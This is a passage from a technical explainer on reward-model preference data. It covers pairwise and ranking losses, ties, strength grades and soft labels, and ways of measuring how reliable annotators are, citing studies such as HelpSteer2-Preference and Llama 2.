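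Katkuri and colleagues also cite Lee, Yi and Oh, who proved that longer rankings can improve efficiency under Plackett-Luce but got better practical results from a method that split them. Lambert names Starling 7B and 34B as early examples of language models trained with a Plackett-Luce loss, and adds that no variant of the standard pairwise loss has become established practice. On this evidence, a developer who already trains on pairs has little reason to switch, as long as the pairs from each prompt stay together.

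### Two near-identical answers and one different answer

All these results assume that the odds of choosing one output over another don't depend on which other outputs are available. Economists call this assumption *independence of irrelevant alternatives*. It fails when some of the outputs are close substitutes.

Suppose a user asks for help with a stressful week. Outputs A and A′ are the same practical checklist with a few words changed, and output B is a sympathetic message. Half of the annotators want a checklist and half want sympathy. Annotators split evenly between B and either checklist because their tastes are divided. They also split evenly between A and A′, because they have no reason to prefer one.

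Bradley-Terry gives all three outputs the same score based on these pairs, so Plackett-Luce predicts that each will be picked as the best of three a third of the time. But B wins half the time, since everyone who wants sympathy picks it, and the checklists share the other half. Adding A′ has changed the odds between B and A from 1:1 to 2:1. The economist Gérard Debreu introduced this example in 1960, and the classic version concerns travellers who choose between red and blue buses.

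The format and the loss now affect the scores. The table shows how each method would score B, relative to a checklist, given unlimited data from these annotators.

| Data and loss | Score of B minus score of A | Predicted chance that B beats A (true value 50%) |
|---|---|---|
| Separate pairs, or rankings split into pairs | 0 | 50% |
| Best-of-three picks, Plackett-Luce loss | 0.69 | 67% |
| Full rankings, Plackett-Luce loss | −0.25 | 44% |

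The picks overrate B because the two checklists split their supporters. The supposedly more efficient loss, which treats each full ranking as a series of choices, underrates B. The checklists always end up next to each other, so B comes either first or last. It wins one choice when it comes first but loses two when it comes last. In this example, splitting the rankings into pairs gives the right prediction for every pair.

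Near-duplicates are likely when a developer samples several outputs from one model. Removing them before annotators see them would reduce the problem, but outputs with different wording can still appeal to the same people.

### What pairs cannot reveal about tastes

The checklists cause trouble because an annotator who likes one also likes the other. In *Learning Correlated Reward Models*, Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues (2025) asked what data a developer needs to learn such correlations. They used a *probit* model, in which an output's *utility* (how much an annotator likes it) follows a bell curve across annotators, and the utilities of different outputs may be correlated.

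They proved that pairwise data cannot identify the correlations. For any probit model with at least three options, infinitely many other combinations of averages and correlations predict the same result for every pair. For example, when all outputs have the same average utility, the difference between two utilities follows a bell curve centred on zero. A stronger correlation narrows the curve, but half of it still lies on each side of zero, so each output wins half the time.

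A choice among three does depend on the correlations. With equal averages, the probability that B is best is

$$P(B \text{ is best}) = \frac{1}{4} + \frac{\arcsin \rho}{2\pi}$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between B's lead over A and B's lead over A′. If all three utilities vary equally and B's is independent of the others, $\rho$ equals $(1 + c)/2$, where $c$ is the correlation between the utilities of A and A′.

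| Correlation between A and A′ | B beats A in a pair | B is best of three |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 50% | 29% |
| 0 | 50% | 33% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 38% |
| 0.9 | 50% | 45% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% |

Cherapanamjeri and colleagues proved that three-way choices are enough in general. B beats C either when B is the best of the three or when the order is A, B, C, so

$$P(A \succ B \succ C) = P(B \succ C) - P(B \text{ is best})$$

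Best-of-three picks and pairwise frequencies together give the probability of every order of three outputs. Those probabilities determine the averages and correlations of the utilities, except for the overall scale and shifts that affect all utilities equally, which cannot be inferred from choices. The number of rankings of three that the method needs grows roughly with the square of the number of options.

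The experiments used six items that a person had ranked or rated. Each method received that person's order for four of them and predicted which of the other two the person preferred. On artificial data with equal averages and strong correlations, the probit model trained on best-of-three choices was right 79% of the time. The same model trained on pairs was right 50% of the time, no better than chance. A *logit* model, the standard choice model that assumes independence of irrelevant alternatives, was also right 50% of the time.

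The gains on real data were much smaller. On one set of sushi rankings, accuracy was 68% for the best-of-three probit model, 66% for the logit model and 65% for the pairwise probit model. On jokes and on films from Netflix and MovieLens, the best-of-three model did about as well as the logit model and beat the pairwise probit model by one to five percentage points. The pairwise model probably did worse because it can learn correlations that aren't there, as it did on artificial data. Some items are more popular than others, and a model that ignores correlations already captures this.

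Correlations mattered more for choosing a set of options. For the best two-item sushi menu, the logit model selected fatty tuna and ordinary tuna, which appeal to many of the same people. The best-of-three model selected tuna and sea urchin. Sea urchin divides opinion and appeals to people who are less keen on tuna.

The experiments used a fixed list of items that many people had judged. A language model's outputs are usually new, and often only one annotator judges them, so a reward model would have to learn correlations between kinds of answer rather than between individual answers. Rankings contain information about correlations, but splitting them into shuffled pairs discards it, and the Plackett-Luce loss cannot use it because its model does not include correlations. Another option is to record which annotator made each choice. In the experiments, a method that learned each person's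 tastes from their other ratings did about as well as the best-of-three model on the strongly correlated artificial data and on the sushi rankings.

### What a Bradley-Terry fit recovers when its assumptions fail

Bradley-Terry can represent a set of preferences only if the odds multiply. If A beats B by 3 to 1 and B beats C by 3 to 1, then A must beat C by 9 to 1, or 90% of the time. Real annotators may not oblige. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, showed that the standard loss then finds the closest available fit. Up to a constant, it equals

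$$\sum_{\text{pairs } i,j} w_{ij}\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(p_{ij} \,\|\, \sigma(r_i - r_j)\big)$$

where $p_{ij}$ is the true share of annotators who prefer $i$ to $j$, and $w_{ij}$ is the share of all comparisons that involve that pair. $D_{\text{KL}}$, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how badly the predicted probability matches the true one. Pairs that annotators compare more often therefore have more influence on the scores.

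This can change the winner. For example, three of five annotators might rank the outputs A, B, C, while the other two rank them B, C, A.

| Pair | Share who prefer the first output | Majority winner |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | 60% | A |
| A against C | 60% | A |
| B against C | 100% | B |

Sixty percent of annotators prefer A to each of the other two outputs. But if annotators compare every pair equally often, the Bradley-Terry fit puts B first and predicts that 58% of annotators prefer B to A. *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* (Xiao, Shi and colleagues, 2025) explains, drawing on earlier work, that with equal numbers of comparisons per pair, the fit orders outputs by their *Borda count*, the sum of their win rates against all the others. B's win rates add up to 1.4 (0.4 + 1.0) and A's to 1.2 (0.6 + 0.6). If the developer instead collects more than twice as many comparisons of A and B as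 of each other pair, A comes first, even though annotators' preferences are the same.

Developers can avoid a misfit by drawing the chosen and rejected outputs independently from two separate sources, such as a strong model and a weak one. Pukdee and colleagues proved that Bradley-Terry fits such pairs exactly. The score then measures how much more likely the first source is than the second to produce a given output. This is a measure of quality only if the sources differ in nothing else.

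### Taking a majority vote on each pair first

If several annotators have judged each pair, the developer can take a majority vote and train on one label per pair. Xiao and colleagues proved that the resulting reward model ranks outputs by how many others they beat, a voting method called the *Copeland rule*. In the example, A beats two outputs, B beats one and C beats none, so A comes first. Any output that a majority prefers to each alternative gets the highest score.

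Majority voting isn't always an improvement. Two of the five annotators ranked A last, while everyone ranked B first or second, so a developer who wants answers that few people dislike may prefer the Borda result. Voting also gives a 51% majority and a unanimous one the same label, so the gaps between scores no longer reflect how many annotators agreed, even if the order is right. In the example, the three majority labels all fit one order, so the loss keeps falling as the gaps grow, and only early stopping or a penalty on large scores limits the gaps.

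Many datasets have only one label per pair, so majority voting changes nothing. Xiao and colleagues point out that the standard fit therefore already follows the Copeland rule on such data, and suggest that this helps explain why RLHF works well in practice. They call this agreement largely incidental, a result of developers saving money on labels. However, the "majority" on each pair is then one annotator's choice. If one person ranked all the outputs, the fit reproduces that person's order, including any reversals caused by uneven attention.

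The proof also assumes that each output's score can be adjusted independently. A real reward model shares its parameters across thousands of prompts, so when annotators with different tastes label similar prompts, its scores are a compromise between their preferences. Collecting only one label per pair doesn't prevent this, and the scores may again depend on how often the developer sampled each kind of comparison.

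## Asking for strength of preference, ties and scores

A bare choice shows that output A beat output B, but not whether A won narrowly, whether the annotator could tell the two apart, or whether either was any good. Asking about these takes little extra time, since the annotator has already read both outputs. The answers help only if the training loss uses them and annotators mean roughly the same thing by "slightly better".

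The table shows the three usual additions applied to the opening flu question, where answer A was correct and friendly and answer B wrongly recommended antibiotics.

| Addition | Question on the screen | Answer | Stored value | Change to the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strength of preference | Is your choice slightly better, better or much better? | Much better | 3 | A margin, a weight or a soft label |
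| Tie option | Which is better: A, B or about the same? | A | 1 (a tie is 0.5, a win for B is 0) | A soft label |
| Separate scores | How helpful is each output, from 1 to 5? | A: 5, B: 1 | 5 and 1 | Squared error on each score replaces the pairwise loss |

A *soft label* is a number between 0 and 1 that takes the place of the all-or-nothing record of which output won.

### Margins and weights

For the Llama 2 chat models, Meta collected more than 1.4 million comparisons. According to *Llama 2* (2023), annotators chose between two outputs and then graded their choice as "significantly better", "better", "slightly better" or "negligibly better/unsure". Meta built the grade into the reward model's loss as a margin $m$, which was larger for stronger grades:

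$$L = -\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}} - m)$$

When the reward model already scores the preferred response 3 points higher, the standard loss has a gradient of only 0.05 towards widening the gap. With a margin of 3, the gradient is 0.50, the same as the standard loss gives when the two scores are equal. Setting larger margins for stronger grades therefore trains the model to put larger gaps between those pairs.

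The margin made Meta's helpfulness reward model more accurate, especially on pairs that differed clearly. The final model agreed with 80.7% of held-out "significantly better" labels, 67.5% of "better", 60.9% of "slightly better" and 54.7% of "negligibly better" ones. The last figure is close to the 50% expected from guessing, but annotators also agree less with each other on such pairs, so it may reflect noise in the labels as much as errors by the model.

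Margins also stop score gaps from matching preference probabilities. If 75% of annotators prefer A, adding a margin of 1 to every label raises the best-fitting gap from 1.10 to 1.78, and the usual formula then predicts that 86% prefer A. *Towards Understanding the Influence of Reward Margin on Preference Model Performance* (2024) argues that a margin must not over-penalise subtle differences in quality. It proposes margins that adjust to the reward model's confidence, which would save the cost of human grades.

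Researchers at NVIDIA tried a simpler use of the grade. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, multiplied the standard loss by it:

$$L = -m \log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$$

This has the same effect as including a "much better" pair three times in the data. The table compares the losses for such a pair.

| Score of chosen output minus score of rejected output | Standard loss | Margin of 3 | Weight of 3 |
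|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.69 | 0.15 |
| 1 | 0.31 | 2.13 | 0.94 |
| −1 | 1.31 | 4.02 | 3.94 |
| −3 | 3.05 | 6.00 | 9.15 |

With the margin, a correctly ordered pair with a gap of 1 has a higher loss than a wrongly ordered pair does under the standard loss. Wang and colleagues suggest that this could lead the model away from correct predictions. But the margin still widens the gap in the right direction on that pair, so any harm would have to come from its effect on other pairs. The weighted loss pushes hardest on strongly graded pairs that the model gets wrong, where the push approaches 3, while with a margin it can't exceed 1.

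### Scores and graded choices on the same outputs

HelpSteer2-Preference collected both scores and choices for the same outputs, which allows a fair comparison of the two. Each annotator scored two outputs for a prompt on five-point scales for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, then picked one of six options, from "Response 1 is much better" to "Response 2 is much better". Wang and colleagues left out a tie option so that annotators would look harder for differences, but let them reject both outputs as invalid.

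Three to five people judged most pairs. The researchers kept the three most similar grades for each pair, averaged them and rounded the result. They dropped the 10% of pairs where even those three grades were far apart, and the 22% where the average rounded to zero. This left 7,118 pairs. Agreement, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, rose from 0.49 to 0.88 over these steps. Much of that rise follows from the procedure itself, which discards the annotations that disagree.

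They then trained reward models from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct and tested them on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 tasks in which the model must give the better of two outputs the higher score.

| Training data and loss | RewardBench accuracy |
|---|---|
| Helpfulness scores, squared error | 93.0% |
| Choices, standard loss | 91.5% |
| Choices, margin | 91.5% |
| Choices, weighted by grade | 92.7% |
| Scores first, then choices with the standard loss | 92.7% |
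| Scores first, then choices with a margin | 93.0% |
| Scores first, then choices weighted by grade | 93.7% |

Wang and colleagues conclude that the choice between scores and comparisons matters little if the loss uses everything annotators recorded, and that the two work best together. Extrapolating from the score-trained model through the combined one then raised accuracy to 94.1%.

The evidence for combining them is suggestive. The 0.7-point gain from adding weighted choices is small, given that each result has a standard error of about half a point with this many tasks and that the researchers also used RewardBench to select which version of each model to report. When they trained language models directly with DPO, the differences between the standard, margin and weighted versions were within the margin of error on the two benchmarks that had one.

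A follow-up experiment gives firmer support for collecting choices separately. The researchers turned the helpfulness scores into pairs, treating the higher-scoring output as the winner. Adding these pairs to the score-trained model left its accuracy at 92.9%. DPO on the converted pairs also did worse than DPO on real choices, winning 32.6% of comparisons against a reference model on AlpacaEval 2.0, compared with 40.4%. This may be partly because scores are coarse, since annotators still preferred one output in 45.5% of pairs with equal helpfulness scores.

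RewardBench has since become a poor test. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) points out that top models exceed 95% on it and that some of its answers can be guessed from formatting. In the maths tasks, for example, correct and incorrect solutions format the final answer differently. The paper adopted the weighted loss because of the earlier result and did not report a new comparison.

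### What "much better" means

More than 6,400 people labelled the 40,476 pairs in HelpSteer3-Preference. Its guidelines tie each grade to the gap between the helpfulness scores the annotator has just given.

| Grade | Gap in helpfulness (out of 5) | Typical case |
|---|---|---|
| Slightly better | 0 to 1 | A minor difference or a matter of taste |
| Better | 1 to 2 | Both are correct, but one is significantly clearer or better formatted |
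| Much better | 2 or more | One is entirely correct and the other contains a major mistake |

The ranges overlap, so an annotator who sees a gap of 1 can choose either "slightly better" or "better". Linking the grades to the scores should make annotators more consistent, but it makes the grades less useful as independent evidence because they partly repeat the scores.

The guidelines also allow "much better" for major differences in readability and formatting. A comparison decided by a factual error and one decided by bad layout can therefore be stored as the same value, and the weighted loss triples the influence of both. Strength grades record how much a difference mattered to the annotator, but not what the difference was.

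The instructions for both HelpSteer datasets also tell annotators to prefer the shorter output when they consider two outputs tied. If all the annotators follow this rule for a pair, their grades agree, the pair passes the filters, and the reward model learns from it that shorter is better. This preference comes from the instructions, so it isn't evidence of what annotators like.

### Soft labels and why finer grades can help

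Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, convert grades into soft labels. On a five-level scale, "better" becomes 1, "slightly better" 0.75, "the same" 0.5, "slightly worse" 0.25 and "worse" 0. With $Z$ as the label for output A, the loss is

$$L = -Z \log \sigma(r_A - r_B) - (1 - Z) \log \sigma(r_B - r_A)$$

The push to widen the gap between A's score and B's is $Z - \sigma(r_A - r_B)$. For "slightly better", it falls to zero at a gap of 1.10, where the model predicts a 75% preference for A. If the gap is 2, the same label pushes the scores closer together. With margins or weights, even the weakest preference always pushes them further apart.

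The theory's one assumption is that the label for a pair, averaged over annotators, equals the share of the population that prefers A. Liu and colleagues call this the wisdom of the crowd, after a 1907 report on a competition to guess the weight of an ox. The 787 guesses averaged 1,197 pounds, and the ox weighed 1,198.

Suppose that 80% of people prefer A. The table shows how labels on different scales could average 0.8.

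| Labels allowed | Labels that annotators give | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | 1 from 80%, 0 from 20% | 0.16 |
| 0, 0.5 and 1 | 1 from 60%, 0.5 from 40% | 0.06 |
| 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1 | 1 from 20%, 0.75 from 80% | 0.01 |

The loss is linear in the label, so labels with the same average lead to the same reward model given unlimited data. With limited data, finer labels add less noise. Liu and colleagues proved that the *Rademacher complexity*, a measure of how easily a class of models can fit random noise, is never higher with graded labels than with plain choices. A lower complexity tightens the guaranteed limit on how much worse a model does on new data than on its training data. The proof doesn't establish the size of the benefit, and there is none if annotators have five options but use only the two extremes. The theory also covers DPO.

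The assumption is questionable because the strength of one person's preference is different from the share of people who agree. If two outputs are identical except that one contains a typo, nearly everyone will prefer the clean one, but only slightly. A soft label of 0.75 trains the reward model to predict that a quarter of people prefer the output with the typo, and collecting more labels won't correct this. Liu and colleagues propose telling annotators that "slightly better" means that 75% of the population would prefer the output. That would make the labels fit the theory, but annotators would have to predict other people's opinions, which they may not do well.

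The experiments did not test this assumption, because the labels came from a strong reward model instead of people and satisfied it by design. The researchers trained two small models on different versions of these labels. Accuracy rose on RewardBench, which differed from the training data.

| Labels | Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters | Gemma 2, 2 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Plain choices | 76.7% | 82.4% |
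| Three levels | 80.2% | 85.8% |
| Five levels | 81.0% | 85.8% |
| Exact probabilities | 81.9% | 87.0% |

Adding a middle option produced most of the gain. On data like the training set, the format made a difference of less than one percentage point.

### What to do with ties

Without a tie option, annotators have to invent a preference when two outputs are equally good, as people did when ranking summaries for repetition. But annotators may also use a tie option to avoid difficult decisions. Meta's "negligibly better/unsure" grade is a compromise that records which way the annotator leaned and marks the choice as doubtful.

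A developer who lets people mark ties must decide how to train on them. Suppose that of 100 people who compare A and B, 20 prefer A, 10 prefer B, and 70 find them about the same.

| Treatment of ties | Score of A minus score of B | Implied share who prefer A in a forced choice |
|---|---|---|
| Drop them | 0.69 | 67% |
| Model them separately | 0.41 | 60% |
| Count each as half a win for each output | 0.20 | 55% |

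Dropping ties is common, partly because the standard loss doesn't account for them. Dropping them wastes labels and, in this example, makes a pair that most people couldn't choose between look like a clear win for A.

The middle row uses the Rao-Kupper model from 1967, which adds a threshold $\lambda$ of at least 1 to Bradley-Terry:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + \lambda e^{r_B}}$$

The probability of B winning has the same form, and the remaining probability is that of a tie. In the example, $\lambda$ is 6. Liu and colleagues object that the threshold needs tuning, that finer grades need more thresholds, and that a reward model doesn't need to predict how often people will see a tie. They prefer to count a tie as 0.5, which pulls the two scores together.

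They also varied the share of ties in the dataset, again using simulated labels and keeping the total at 32,768 pairs. Replacing a quarter to three quarters of the choices with ties slightly raised accuracy on similar data, by up to about two points, and had no consistent effect on RewardBench. In this setting, a tie was therefore about as useful for training as a choice. Training failed when every pair was a tie, because a model can fit such data by giving every output the same score. Researchers can also construct ties deliberately to train a reward model to ignore certain features.

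### When scores and choices disagree

If scores and choices measured the same quality, the output with the higher score would usually win a direct comparison. *Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) tested this on 500 pairs of outputs from Alpaca-7B, an early chatbot. One group of 13 crowdworkers scored each output separately from 1 to 7. Another 13 saw the outputs in pairs and chose one or called them equal. When three people's answers were combined in each format, the two formats disagreed on 59.4% of pairs.

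| Result of the two formats | Share of pairs |
|---|---|
| Same winner | 27.3% |
| Equal in both | 13.3% |
| Equal in one format, a winner in the other | 45.0% |
| Opposite winners | 14.2% |

In most of the disagreements, one format produced a tie and the other produced a winner. The two formats produced opposite winners much less often, although they did so on a third of the pairs where both produced a winner.

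In a further test, Bansal and colleagues showed annotators both outputs together and had them score each one. The preferences implied by these scores differed from those implied by scoring each output alone in 58% of 500 comparisons. Simply showing the outputs together may therefore change how people score them.

The researchers' explanation is that the format changes which qualities annotators attend to. Annotators comparing outputs could focus on whatever differs between them, while a single score may depend more on whether the output meets the request. For credit assignment, this would mean that the format helps determine which feature earns the label.

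The evidence for this explanation is weak. It comes from asking annotators to explain a few of their judgements, and the paper gives opposite accounts of its main example. According to the abstract, people score dense answers higher but favour accuracy when comparing answers. In the detailed example, people who compared the outputs favoured the denser one, while those who scored them penalised it.

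Noise could explain much of the disagreement between the two formats, because different people worked in each and pairs with inconsistent results tended to be close in quality. When Bansal and colleagues measured agreement within the comparison format, they gave half credit if only one of the two answers was "equal". By this rule, one annotator agreed with the verdict of three others 62.7% of the time, and results from the two formats agreed 63.1% of the time. These figures aren't fully comparable, because each format's result combined three people's answers and should have been steadier than one person's. A convincing test would need a baseline in which separate groups judge the same pairs in the same format.

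Using AI annotators removes differences between people, but their answers were still inconsistent. GPT-3.5's answers differed across formats on 58% of comparisons, and GPT-4's on 50%. Both models are now old. GPT-3.5 also had many ties, partly because the researchers recorded a tie whenever its choice changed with the order of the outputs.

HelpSteer2-Preference later reported a very different result, a correlation of 0.90 between the gap in two outputs' helpfulness scores and the graded preference. The same people gave both judgements in one sitting, scores first, and each average combined several annotations. People who have just given one output a 4 and the other a 2 are unlikely to prefer the lower-scored one. The high correlation therefore shows that the formats can agree, but not that they would agree if annotators used them independently.

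The format also affected which model appeared better. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on GPT-3.5's scores and another on its choices, and used each to select the best of 64 Alpaca outputs. They measured the gain in win rate against a reference model. When people compared outputs directly, the gain was 11.2 points for the choice-trained model and 5.3 for the score-trained one. When people scored outputs separately, the gain was 4.3 points for the choice-trained model and 5.0 for the score-trained one. A developer who trains and evaluates in the same format may therefore overestimate the improvement.

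### When each addition is worth asking for

Asking for a strength grade adds very little time when outputs are long. Marking passages added only about half a minute to a seven-minute comparison, and picking a grade should take less. Even if the loss ignores the grades, a developer can use them to filter the data or to report accuracy separately for clear and close pairs. According to Liu and colleagues, Meta merged its top two grades for Llama 3 and discarded pairs with weaker grades. A developer can also use grades to check whether annotators repeat their own choices more reliably on clear pairs.

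A tie option is most useful when many outputs are nearly equal, as outputs from one model often are. It is worth offering only if the developer trains on the ties. Otherwise, making labellers choose one output and letting them mark the preference as weak preserves more information.

Scoring each output separately takes more thought, but it shows whether an output is good. The helpfulness model trained by Wang and colleagues returned values between about 0 and 4, where 4 meant perfectly helpful. Their best pairwise model gave scores from −33.5 to 2.7, and an output that scored −15 was as likely to have been chosen as rejected. Separate scores are therefore better for removing bad examples from training data or noticing that both outputs are unacceptable. A single score for one quality still doesn't separate features, which requires a question about each.

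All three additions depend on annotators using the scale in the same way. In HelpSteer3-Preference, one vendor's annotators mostly gave clear preferences, while another vendor's annotators, who labelled the multilingual pairs, gave more hedged ones. Wang and colleagues suggest that the vendors may have trained people differently, or that the multilingual prompts were easier. If training was the reason, the weighted loss gave some pairs twice the influence of others because of how their annotators had been taught to use the scale.

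Differences in how annotators use the grades can reverse a result. Suppose three annotators find A slightly better and two find B much better. A majority vote picks A, and so does the HelpSteer procedure, which keeps the three most similar grades. If the developer instead trains on all five labels with the weighted loss, A has a total weight of 3 and B has 6, so the reward model predicts that 67% of people prefer B. That may be reasonable if the two annotators noticed a serious error, but it is a mistake if they call every preference strong. To find out, a developer can give all annotators the same set of pairs and compare how often each person uses each grade. Anyone who uses "much better" far more often than the others needs retraining, or their grades need to be corrected before they are used in the loss.

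## Checking how reliable the labels are

A developer can check preference labels in four ways: have two people judge the same pair, ask one person again later, swap the order of the outputs, and look for cycles, in which annotators prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Each check works on a small sample, and none requires knowing the right answer. The checks measure consistency, and consistent labels can still be wrong. Inconsistent labels have several possible causes, and the remedy for one can make another worse.

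### Agreement between two annotators

Suppose one output in each pair is better, and two annotators, working independently, each pick it 75% of the time. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

$$0.75 \times 0.75 + 0.25 \times 0.25 = 0.625$$

An agreement rate of 62.5% looks only a little better than the 50% that coin tosses would give, yet each annotator is right three times out of four. Working backwards from an agreement rate $a$, each annotator's accuracy is

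$$p = \frac{1 + \sqrt{2a - 1}}{2}$$

This formula assumes that every pair is equally hard. If annotators are always right on half of the pairs and guess on the other half, they are still right 75% of the time overall, but they now agree on 75% of pairs. Average accuracy lies between the agreement rate and the formula's result if the two annotators make independent errors, are equally accurate on any given pair and never do worse than guessing.

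| Agreement rate | Possible average accuracy | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| 62.5% | 62.5% to 75% | 0.25 |
| 70% | 70% to 82% | 0.40 |
| 80% | 80% to 89% | 0.60 |
| 90% | 90% to 95% | 0.80 |

The weakness of using agreement between annotators to check labels is that it assumes they make errors independently. For example, two annotators who always pick the longer output agree on every pair, whether or not the longer output is better.

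The last column corrects for chance. *Cohen's kappa* is $(a - c)/(1 - c)$, where $c$ is the agreement expected from how often each annotator uses each option, and *Fleiss' kappa* extends it to three or more annotators. With two options and a random display order, $c$ is about 50%, but it can be far higher in other tasks. Two annotators who checked materials for *PairPref* (2026), a benchmark of how models use remembered preferences, agreed 97.75% of the time on one question. Both used the same one answer for nearly every item, so the agreement expected by chance was 97.77% and kappa was −0.01. Their agreement on the routine cases is no evidence that they would agree on the exceptions.

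### Agreement in recent datasets

Much of the disagreement in recent data is over whether to call a tie. For *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026), six people compared 120 pairs of answers, and the researchers left out the person who agreed least with the rest. Krippendorff's alpha for the other five was 0.47. In 63% of their disagreements, one person called a tie and the other picked a winner. When two people both picked a winner, kappa averaged 0.68, which corresponds to about 84% raw agreement.

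In *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (2024), a group of trained experts and a group of outside annotators judged the same 209 pairs. The groups gave the same verdict on 70% of pairs and picked opposite winners on only 4.5%. On the remaining quarter, one group called a tie and the other picked a winner.

Other studies also find moderate agreement. In *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026), three raters judged 400 pairs of responses in dementia-care conversations, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.52. For *PARIKSHA*, Watts, Gumma and colleagues (2024) had three people judge each of 21,690 comparisons in ten Indian languages. Kappa was 0.54 overall, 0.50 on prompts about local culture and 0.57 on prompts about health and finance. In *TaP* (2025), raw agreement approached 80% on 300 pairs.

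The older figures researchers often quote fall in the same range. *Same Words, Different Judgments* (Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly, 2026) lists agreement of 73–77% for OpenAI's summarisation data from 2020 and 63% for Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data from 2022. By the table above, 63% agreement would mean single labels were right between 63% and 75% of the time. The studies used different prompts, models and answer options, so the figures don't show whether annotation has improved.

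Filtering makes some published figures look much better, as it did for HelpSteer2-Preference. Wang and colleagues report a weighted kappa of 0.89 for HelpSteer3-Preference, but they calculated it after similar filtering.

Pooling also raises reliability. Broukhim and colleagues asked people to rate chatbot responses on a slider from 1 to 100 and calculated the *intraclass correlation*, the share of the variation in ratings that comes from the responses themselves. It was 0.24 for a single rater of text and 0.74 for the average of about nine. A standard formula connects the two figures:

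$$R_k = \frac{k R_1}{1 + (k-1) R_1}$$

Here $R_1$ is the reliability of one rater and $R_k$ is the reliability of the average over $k$ raters. By this formula, reaching a reliability of 0.9 would take 29 raters. Comparisons may be more reliable, because a rater's habit of scoring everything generously counts as error in this measure but cancels out when that rater compares two responses.

High reliability in pooled data is weak evidence that individual labels are reliable. *LLMAdBench* (2026), a study of how people react to advertising in chatbot responses, repeatedly split the labels into random halves and estimated preferences from each half. The two sets of estimates had a reliability of about 0.97. This shows that the overall pattern is reproducible, but not that any one annotator would give the same label twice.

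### Asking the same person again

If annotators disagree because their tastes differ, each should still make the same choice when shown the same pair again. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) includes a rare test of this on chatbot answers. Participants compared two answers to a question from their own ChatGPT history, one written with access to facts about them and one without. Three days later, ten of them judged some of the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices.

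| Grade given the first time | Same output preferred three days later | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Slightly better | 17 of 29 | 59% |
| Much better | 34 of 46 | 74% |
| All comparisons | 51 of 75 | 68% |

The rate is low considering that the researchers had screened the pairs for substantial differences in content. They responded by testing their reward model only on pairs that participants had graded "much better".

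The sample is small. If the 75 comparisons were independent, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 57% to 79%, but they came from ten people, so the real uncertainty is larger. The gap between the two grades could be due to chance. The scale also included "about the same", so some of the 24 misses may be ties rather than reversals.

A reward model can be more than 68% accurate even when the repeat rate is 68%. The same arithmetic applies as for two annotators. If participants had a usual choice for each pair and departed from it at random, they would make that choice between 68% and 80% of the time, and a model that had learned these usual choices would predict their labels with the same accuracy.

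A developer needs about 330 repeated comparisons, preferably from many people, to estimate a repeat rate to within five percentage points. The delay between showings also matters, because someone who sees a pair again after ten minutes may remember their first answer.

### Swapping the order on the screen

In HelpSteer2-Preference, annotators preferred the second response in 41.6% of pairs and the first in 36.5%. Wang and colleagues offer two explanations: stronger models may have written more of the second responses, or the response read last may have made a stronger impression. The separate helpfulness scores show the same pattern, with the second response scoring higher in 39.3% of pairs and the first in 33.9%. This doesn't establish which explanation is right, because the scorers had also seen both responses in that order.

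Randomising the order of the responses would have made it possible to tell the explanations apart. Broukhim and colleagues balanced the order across participants and found that people rated the response shown second about 2.6 points higher on a 100-point scale. They showed the responses one after the other, so the effect may differ when both appear together.

Showing a pair in both orders lets a developer measure the effect of position. Suppose A wins 70% of the time when it comes first and 60% when it comes second. The log-odds of A winning are 0.85 and 0.41. Their average, 0.63, is the difference in quality and corresponds to a 65% preference for A. Half the gap between the two log-odds, 0.22, is the advantage of coming first.

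An average grade near zero doesn't rule out position effects. In HelpSteer3-Preference, the mean grade was −0.003 on a scale from −3 to 3, but people who favour the first output could be cancelling out people who favour the second. To detect this, the developer needs each annotator to judge some pairs twice, with the order swapped the second time. Watts and colleagues repeated 10% of their pairs in reverse order, and the human verdict stayed the same more than 90% of the time on average. This is much higher than the 68% above, perhaps because they used the majority vote of three people on each pair and their models ranged from very weak to very strong.

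When a comparison is repeated with the two responses swapped, a changed answer could come from the new order or from ordinary inconsistency, so some repeats should keep the original order. Annotators can also be tested with pairs of identical responses. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), which collected ratings of how similar two responses are, included such pairs to check that annotators noticed they were identical. In a preference task with no tie option, an annotator who picks the left-hand copy nine times out of ten is responding to position.

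Randomising the order of the outputs can make agreement look too low if the data record "left" or "right" instead of which output won. Two people who prefer the same output but saw it on different sides will then appear to disagree. In Broukhim and colleagues' study, agreement on labels stored this way was close to zero.

### Cycles

To look for cycles, a developer needs labels for all three pairs among three outputs to the same prompt. An annotator who has a definite order in mind but makes each choice correctly with probability $p$ produces a cycle with probability $p(1-p)$. That is 9% at 90% accuracy, 19% at 75% and 25% for someone who guesses. Cycles are therefore a poor measure of noise, since a fairly good annotator produces them almost as often as someone who guesses. A rate well above 25% would be more informative, because independent errors can't produce it.

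Most published cycle rates are for AI judges. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), which covers long answers to questions, reports rates of 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4 and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5. It excludes triples in which B beats both A and C, because no result between A and C could then complete a cycle. Excluding them raises the rate that guessing would produce, so cycle rates from different studies can't be compared properly without knowing which triples each study counted.

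One judge can produce cycles without guessing. *ELSPR* (2025) describes two ways this happens with AI judges, both of which could apply to people. Differences between neighbouring outputs may be too small to notice, or the judge may weigh several qualities at once. Suppose an annotator prefers whichever output is better on at least two of three features:

| Output | Accuracy | Clarity | Tone |
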